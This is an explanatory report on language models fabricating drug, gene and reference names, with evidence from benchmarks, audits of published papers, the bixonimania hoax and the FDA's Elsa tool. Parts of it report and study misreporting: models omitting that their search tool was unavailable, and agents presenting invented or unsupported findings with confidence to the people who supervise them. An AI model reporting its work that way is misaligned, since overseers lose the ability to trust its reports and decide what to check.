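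The final answers improved only modestly. On the largest group of gene sets, the names GeneAgent gave had an average similarity of 0.705 to the official names, compared with 0.689 for GPT-4 alone.

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the functions of 56 gene sets and compared its terms with the significant results of enrichment analysis. They treated a term with no match as a possible fabrication. The share of such terms was 44% when GPT-4 had only the genes and 19% when it also had GeneAgent's verification reports. But the reports can include results from g:Profiler, the same tool that supplied the list of correct terms, so GPT-4 may have copied some correct terms from the reports. An unmatched term can also be a real function that was not statistically significant.

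GeneAgent sometimes rejected accurate names because its databases covered too little, and sometimes approved wrong ones after consulting an unsuitable database.

### Retrieval from many linked sources

Newer systems search many databases at once. *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* (Joy and Su, 2026) presents one that identifies the drugs and diseases in a question and looks them up in 61 linked sources. The system then turns the records into short sentences of the form "drug X inhibits gene Y" and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

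Joy and Su tested retrieval on 798 questions about which gene matters most in how a drug treats a disease. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.8% to 78.6% and GPT-4o mini's from 51% to 75.8%, so the small model with retrieval beat the large one without it. GPT-4o mini cost about a seventeenth as much per token at the time, though retrieved text makes prompts longer.

The gain depends on the question. When models had to name a drug that treats a disease through a given biological process, overall accuracy stayed about the same. For GPT-4o, the number of answers that closely matched the reference rose only from 129 to 144 out of 842.

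These tests also measure correctness rather than fabrication, and the drugs and diseases in the questions already had database identifiers. In a separate test, a language model found everything that needed looking up in 89% to 99% of questions, depending on the type. A system like this could flag dimicillin before the model writes anything, because no record would match it, but Joy and Su didn't test this because they used only real drugs.

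### Web search

Web search covers far more than any set of databases, including drugs and genes too new to be in them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much web search helps in conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three questions, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming. A judging system based on GPT-5-mini then opened the sources and checked whether the reference was correct and whether it supported the claim.

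A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed either check, so a true statement with the wrong citation counted too. The rates are therefore much higher than the share of false statements.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Wrong reference, research papers | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
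| Claim not supported by the source, research papers | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

(GPT-5.2 had its reasoning mode switched on.)

Search removed most of the wrong references but fewer of the unsupported claims. Similarly, GPT-4.1 nearly always named a real pathway, but often one that didn't fit. A quick search is enough to check whether a paper exists, but not to find out what it says, which requires reading it. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

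Search did not help in every subject. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, and Opus's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both models are about a year old, and their successors may do better.

Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. This is another reason to ask about a suspect name in a new conversation.

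### When the source is false or the model ignores it

Retrieved text becomes part of the prompt, and a model may have no good way to tell a genuine paper from a fake one. If a search turns up papers about bixonimania, a made-up disease, the model can treat the disease as real and cite the papers, which makes the error more convincing. Curated databases are safer because experts review the entries, but they cover less. No one knows how often false search results lead models to accept an invented drug or gene.

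A model can also have good evidence and not use it, as Zhang and Li's agents often did when they could see the real gene names. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Sometimes the search itself fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, measures how often a model fails to mention in its final answer that the web search tool it needed was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Users will trust an answer about a drug more if they think the model looked it up, so an unreported failure may be worse than having no search tool.

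### Rejecting real drugs and genes

Models can have trouble telling a rare or new drug from a fictitious one, so a remedy that makes them reject more fictitious names may also make them reject more real ones. The tests of fictitious bacteria and drug affixes both showed signs of this, but nobody seems to have measured how often any remedy makes models reject real drugs or genes that are rare or new.

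A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that models can at least partly distinguish invented items from obscure real ones. The researchers asked short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and the same questions about obscure real ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because obscure items leave some traces in the training data, which encourage a guess, while invented items leave none.

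If so, a little more caution could help by replacing some wrong answers about obscure things with abstentions. Drugs may be harder, though, because a familiar affix like the one in "dimicillin" can prompt a model to guess.

The harm from rejecting a real drug name also depends on how the model words the rejection. Seliciclib, for example, is a real experimental cancer drug. If a model replies that it doesn't recognise the name, the user loses a little time looking it up, but if it replies that there is no such drug, the user may remove a correct entry from a patient's record or a research dataset.

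### What a fair test must report

Testing models only on fictitious names favours those that reject too much. Suppose, with made-up figures, that model A accepts 5% of fictitious drugs and rejects 40% of rare real ones, while model B accepts 20% and rejects 5%. On fictitious names alone, A makes a quarter as many errors as B. If users ask about 1,000 rare real drugs for every 20 fictitious ones, A accepts 1 fictitious drug and rejects 400 real ones, while B accepts 4 and rejects 50. A accepts 3 fewer fictitious drugs but rejects 350 more real ones, so it is the better choice only if accepting one fictitious drug does more harm than about 117 wrong rejections.

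A fair test therefore needs real names as well, with separate results for at least four groups.

| Name in the question | Good answer | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Does not recognise it | Describes it as real |
| Real and common | Correct information | Declines, denies that it exists or gets it wrong |
| Real and rare | Correct information, or does not recognise it | Denies that it exists or makes up details |
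| Real, but newer than the training data | Does not recognise it, or looks it up | Denies that it exists or makes up details |

The test should also report how often the model abstains on rare drugs. The questions should be worded the same way for every group, and the fictitious drugs should have the same affixes as the real ones. Otherwise, a model could do well by reacting to the spelling or the phrasing. Running the test with and without search would show whether the model recognises a name or has to look it up.

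### What developers report

Developers' reports don't yet seem to include such a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. To measure hallucinations, OpenAI reran conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors, and found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor. Neither section of OpenAI's report gives results for invented drug or gene names.

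Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without web access, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower. These are general questions, so the result doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 is also more likely to accept an invented drug.

Tests of false premises are more relevant here. Anthropic tested whether the earlier Claude Mythos Preview resists false premises, and the model did better than previous Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

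## What harm do fabricated names do in research and medicine?

A fabricated drug or gene name does little harm if the first reader looks it up and deletes it, but it can do more if it reaches a paper, a database or a patient's record first. The best-documented damage is to the research literature. Journals have published thousands of references to nonexistent papers and at least one article that treated a made-up disease as real.

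### From an answer to a paper

Suppose a model generates the claim that "POPDC9", a gene that does not exist, is unusually active in failing heart muscle. A biologist who reads this could build a hypothesis on it, plan an experiment, enter the gene in a database and mention it in a paper. Other models could then retrieve the paper and repeat the claim. There is evidence for only some of these steps.

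| Step | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|
| A model names something that does not exist | Documented, mostly in tests that put a fictitious name in the question |
| A researcher bases a hypothesis on it | Inferred |
| A laboratory plans an experiment | Inferred |
| A database records it | Inferred, though researchers have used models to fill in entries about real bacteria |
| A paper mentions it | Documented for one planted disease and for thousands of references |
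| Models repeat it | Documented for the same disease |

Trying to run an experiment would probably expose a fabricated name after a few wasted days. Nobody can buy dimicillin, and a laboratory that wants to measure or delete POPDC9 won't find the DNA sequence it needs. But a review article or a spreadsheet can include POPDC9 for years, because work that consists only of text or computation doesn't require the gene itself.

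Scientists now use AI so much that even rare errors could add up. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. They conclude that the bottleneck in research is moving to later stages such as testing and checking, where scientists would have to catch any false name.

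### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented the disease bixonimania to see whether chatbots would pass it on. Because the name came from researchers rather than a model, the case shows how models accept a false name and how it spreads, but not how often models make one up.

The idea came from her teaching. She explains in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that few of her students knew where models get their information, so she wanted an example they could trace from start to finish. She made up a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to give weight to both.

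In early 2024 the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April. It describes a pink discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light and a program that detects it in photographs with 92% accuracy, but it also contains the words "this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.

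The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It reports a randomised trial with fifty "made-up individuals" and funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Both papers list their lead author as Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that Osmanovic Thunström translates as "the Lying Loser".

Even without the jokes, a specialist would have recognised the papers as fake from their technical errors. Both define blue light as wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The trial also assigns people to skin types such as Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has only six types, numbered I to VI. Some of the references are to earlier research on bixonimania, which can't exist because the condition was invented.

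Chatbots were soon describing bixonimania. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, according to an April 2026 report in *Nature* quoted by Smithsonian magazine. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, but others responded to questions about discoloured eyelids, in which the user had not supplied the false name. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

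She emphasises the role of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that developers use for training. But the first answers came within weeks of the first texts, and developers usually take months to train and release a model, so the chatbots probably found the texts by searching the web. If so, these early answers are better evidence about retrieval than about training data.

A real paper later cited one of the fake ones. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in *Cureus* in November 2024, reports on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. Its discussion section calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites the second preprint. The sentence doesn't affect the study's results, and none of the patients received the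 diagnosis. But it mentioned the disease in a peer-reviewed journal, and Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. That is plausible, though she gives no before-and-after measurements.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication and only after *Nature* had asked about it. According to the retraction notice, the editors lost confidence in the "accuracy or provenance" of the work because of three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. *Nature* published its report on 7 April, and three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content" in its withdrawal notice.

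In March 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label, but a few days later it described the disease as real, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information. Asking chatbots about bixonimania now would be a poor test, because a search turns up accounts of the hoax.

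A viral thread in May 2026 exaggerated the story, claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter aicentral traced that number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of any kind ChatGPT receives in a day.

### References that models make up

Fabricated references are the best-measured parallel to fabricated drugs and genes. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Researchers have counted fabricated references both in models' answers and in published work, which gives some idea of how well people filter them out.

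In the most recent large test of models' answers, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search. A program looked up every title in four indexes, and people reviewed the near matches.

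In 55% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper. The rate ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for the very small Ministral 3B. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined half of the requests. It fabricated 21% of the references it gave, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and fabricated only 13%. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35% on average. Later models may do better, and web search would probably help all of them.

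Many references to real papers were wrong in other ways.

| Model | Named a real paper with a working identifier | Of these, authors correct | Correct in every field, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

When a reference listed the wrong authors, the model had typically given the right first author and made up the rest. Some answers paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one, a study of fat tissue and the heart had the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages, so even a reference with every field correct could be irrelevant.

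For 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication. The models hardly ever reproduced it, and when they fabricated a reference, it was generally a different one. A blacklist of known fake references would therefore catch few new ones, and a blacklist of fake drugs would probably have the same limitation.

The rates themselves do not apply to drugs or genes. The prompt asked for complete references, including authors and an identifier. Models recall such arbitrary details worst, and naming a common drug is much easier.

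### How many get into print?

Two audits of published papers agree that fabricated references rose steeply from mid-2024 but differ widely on how many there are.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They compared each reference that had a PubMed number with the record under that number, and searched four databases for the ones that did not match. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

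Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. They calculated the share of references that they could not match to any known work, then subtracted the share from before late 2022, when most such failures came from formatting errors or unindexed works. This method estimates how many references were fabricated without identifying which ones. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Projected to the end of the year, the excess amounts to about 147,000 fabricated references across the four sources in 2025.

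The two estimates can be compared for PubMed Central alone. Zhao's sample has about 51 references per paper, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* letter reports 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, about 27 times fewer.

Most of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number, which a nonexistent paper should not have. A fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. One commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that publishers' software often attaches these numbers by matching a fake title to the nearest real one. The commenter also found over 300 suspicious articles just by searching reference lists for "Doe J"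 and "Smith J" as coauthors.

Zhao's figure could also be too high, since anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would count as fabrication. A similar problem affected an audit of 50 survey papers about language models. Its first version reported that 17% of references could not be traced. The rate fell to 0.14% (13 of 9,012 references) when the bibliographies came from the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and a failed lookup no longer counted as proof of fabrication, according to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

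Neither large audit proves that a model wrote any particular reference. The *Lancet* letter also mentions paper mills, which produce fake articles for sale, and deliberate misconduct. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing. Most affected papers also had only a few unmatched references among many real ones. This is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking them all.

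Moderation and peer review miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85% of the fabricated references remained after peer review. When the *Lancet* audit ended, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

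Fabricated references also distort who gets credit. When they include real scientists, they tend to name already prominent ones, with 69% more publications than the scientists in comparable real references. One listed Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, as the author of a nonexistent paper.

### Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced an AI tool called Elsa in June 2025 to speed up its work, including clinical reviews. A month later, three employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One source said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable".

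The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The health department said CNN had taken its information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version.

These are staff accounts of a tool that is more than a year old. Engadget gives no count of the invented studies and links none of them to a decision about a drug. The accounts are still useful because they describe reviewers with a deadline and an answer that looks finished, which is when a fabrication is most likely to get through.

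### Drug repurposing

Repurposing means finding a new use for an approved drug. It saves time because the drug has already passed safety tests, as Mou, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing*. An invented drug is by definition a poor candidate, and anyone who checks a model's suggestions against a list of approved drugs will discard it.

A real drug with invented evidence is harder to discard than an invented drug. Olmo 3, for instance, attributed trials of similar drugs to seliciclib. A team that believed such an answer could rank the wrong drug first, and checking the drug's name would not reveal the error.

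An invented gene could also create a false link between a drug and a disease, so it could matter more in a computed network than at a laboratory bench. Some repurposing methods link a drug to a disease if they share genes, and measure the overlap with the Jaccard index. Suppose a drug has four known genes, a disease has five and they share none, so the index is 0. If a model adds the invented gene POPDC9 to both lists, the index rises to 1/10 and the method links the drug to the disease.

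Mou and colleagues think language models are good at combining evidence from many sources but advise researchers to use them with caution. They expect that researchers will still need methods based on biological mechanisms to validate the results.

### Databases

A false entry in a database can spread further than an error in a paper, because other databases and programs copy it automatically. Carefully curated gene databases are fairly well protected, since a curator would look for a sequence or a position in the genome, and POPDC9 has neither. Databases compiled automatically from papers are more exposed, because a mention in a paper may be enough to create an entry.

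Even careful curators can't avoid every bad source. Reactome's curators had to remove or revise dozens of reactions because of retracted papers. Those papers had nothing to do with fabricated names, but removing a fictitious gene from a database would involve similar work. A curator would have to trace every entry that depends on the gene, and users who had downloaded an earlier copy would still have the error.

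Claims about real things pose a more immediate risk. For example, some of the entries on bacterial traits that Münch and colleagues obtained from models are doubtful. Marking such entries as model-generated would let curators find and remove them later.

### Agents that build on their own output

An AI agent working through a long task reads its own earlier notes. If it invents a gene called POPDC9 in the first step and writes the name down, it is likely to accept the gene as real when it reads the name in later steps, because models tend to go along with names that the prompt presents as real.

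It is unclear how often an invented name remains until the end of an agent's task, but the experiments by Chakrabarti and by Fan and colleagues suggest that errors persist in long answers and conversations.

Adding more steps helps less when the same model carries out all of them, because its checks are not independent. If each of five steps had an independent 30% chance of catching a fabricated name, the name would survive all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But a model that misses the name once will probably miss it again for the same reason, so the true survival rate could be much closer to 70%. A single registry lookup, with an instruction to stop if it returns nothing, would help more than having the model reread its own notes several times.

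The instruction to stop matters because software often hides the problem. Enrichment tools, for example, commonly ignore gene symbols they can't match and analyse the rest, so the agent gets a normal-looking result and no reason to doubt POPDC9.

### What could happen to a patient?

No pharmacy can dispense an invented drug such as dimicillin, so it is unlikely to poison anyone directly. But it could delay treatment while staff look for it, or lead someone to substitute a real drug with a similar name.

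Misspellings may be a more realistic danger than deliberately invented names, which seldom appear in medical records, while typing errors do. If a nurse mistypes a medicine's name and the model describes a nonexistent drug instead of flagging the misspelling, its advice on dose or interactions may be wrong for the medicine the patient takes. This is an inference, though models did elaborate on most of the invented details in Omar's clinical cases.

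Bixonimania could have done harm in a similar way. The first preprint claims that most people recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light, and that doctors often confuse the disease with conjunctivitis. Someone with an eye infection who believed this might wear the glasses for two weeks before seeing a doctor.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, classifies the case as harm to health. But its explanation, labeled "AI generated", describes what such misinformation can do and doesn't identify any patient who was hurt. Neither do the accounts in Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine. The studies and press reports discussed here also don't describe any patient harmed by an invented drug.

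Fabricated references could affect patients more indirectly. Maxim Topaz, who led the September test and the *Lancet* audit, points out that doctors rely on guidelines, and that some of the fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews that inform care. Review articles had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers. Topaz gives no example of a treatment that changed as a result.

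In one case reported by Retraction Watch, Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, became suspicious when a colleague asked for two recent papers and she found different articles where they should have been. The references came from an article about mental health after bowel surgery, and 12 of that article's 14 references did not exist.

### How serious is it?

People who study research integrity disagree about how much nonexistent references matter. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit had found "low-hanging fruit". He considers AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem, because nobody has a good way to detect them.

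Invented drugs, genes and pathways probably do less harm overall than unsupported claims about real ones. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 claims name something that doesn't exist and 260 name real things but are unsupported, which is close to the proportions in PathGround's test of GPT-4.1. If readers look up every name and catch 98% of the invented ones, about one invented name remains, along with all 260 unsupported claims. Even if nobody checks, the unsupported claims outnumber the invented names by almost nine to one. Each unsupported claim can also do more harm, because a laboratory can spend a year on the wrong real gene but can't start work on an invented one.

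Peer reviewers and editors do not always check references. Reviewers could have looked up the references in the bioRxiv preprints, but most of the fabrications remained after review. The three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* wrote an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong journal or authors, and the publisher later retracted it. Invented names are also less likely than false claims about real genes to be contradicted by other research. Nobody had published evidence against bixonimania, for example, because nobody else had studied it.

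Still, the fact that people skip checking names is a reason to automate the check, but not to treat nonexistent names as a more serious problem than unsupported claims. Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers verify references before peer review begins. A similar check of drug names and gene symbols would be easy to add, but a person would need to investigate each name it fails to find.

Others see some value in letting models guess, because a model that mentions only established connections will not suggest a new use for an old drug, and many good hypotheses begin as guesses. This is a fair defence of speculative links between real things, but it does little to defend invented names. A laboratory can test whether a drug affects *POPDC1*, but not whether it affects POPDC9, because no such gene exists. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues also suggests that many scientists already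 have more hypotheses than they can test, so better guesses would help them more than additional ones. Unreliable answers could also have the small benefit of hindering novices who want to misuse biological or medical knowledge.

One can also argue that confident invention is a failure of honesty. People who supervise AI-run research can't repeat every step, so they depend on the system's reports of what it did and how sure it is. If it reports an invented gene as confidently as a real one, they can't use its confidence to decide what to check. If it also fails to mention that its search tool was unavailable, they may assume it looked the gene up.

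The supervisor receives the same false report whether or not the model contains any sign that the name is false, so the difference matters little for oversight. One could still object to the word "honesty", since a model misled by a familiar affix may contain no such sign. An agent that presents an unsupported pathway as a finding misleads its supervisor just as much, even if it invents no names, and a lookup will not reveal the problem.

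An invented name is unusually clear evidence of an error. Whether a pathway fits may be a matter of judgment, but if a gene does not exist, nobody, human or machine, checked that claim. The editors of *Cureus* seem to have reasoned this way when they lost confidence in a whole article because of three bad references.

Experts disagree about how far to take that reasoning. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health thinks the decision should depend on how much the results rely on the reference, and Topaz agrees. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, although in one paper 18 of 30 appeared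 to be fabricated. Topaz considers a correction more proportionate than retraction when a paper has only one or two and they are incidental.

Resnik's rule seems fairer to authors, but someone has to read the paper closely enough to judge what each reference supports. It would be sensible to treat an invented drug or gene in an AI-written report the same way. Deleting the name is not enough, because the process that let the name through also produced the claims around it.
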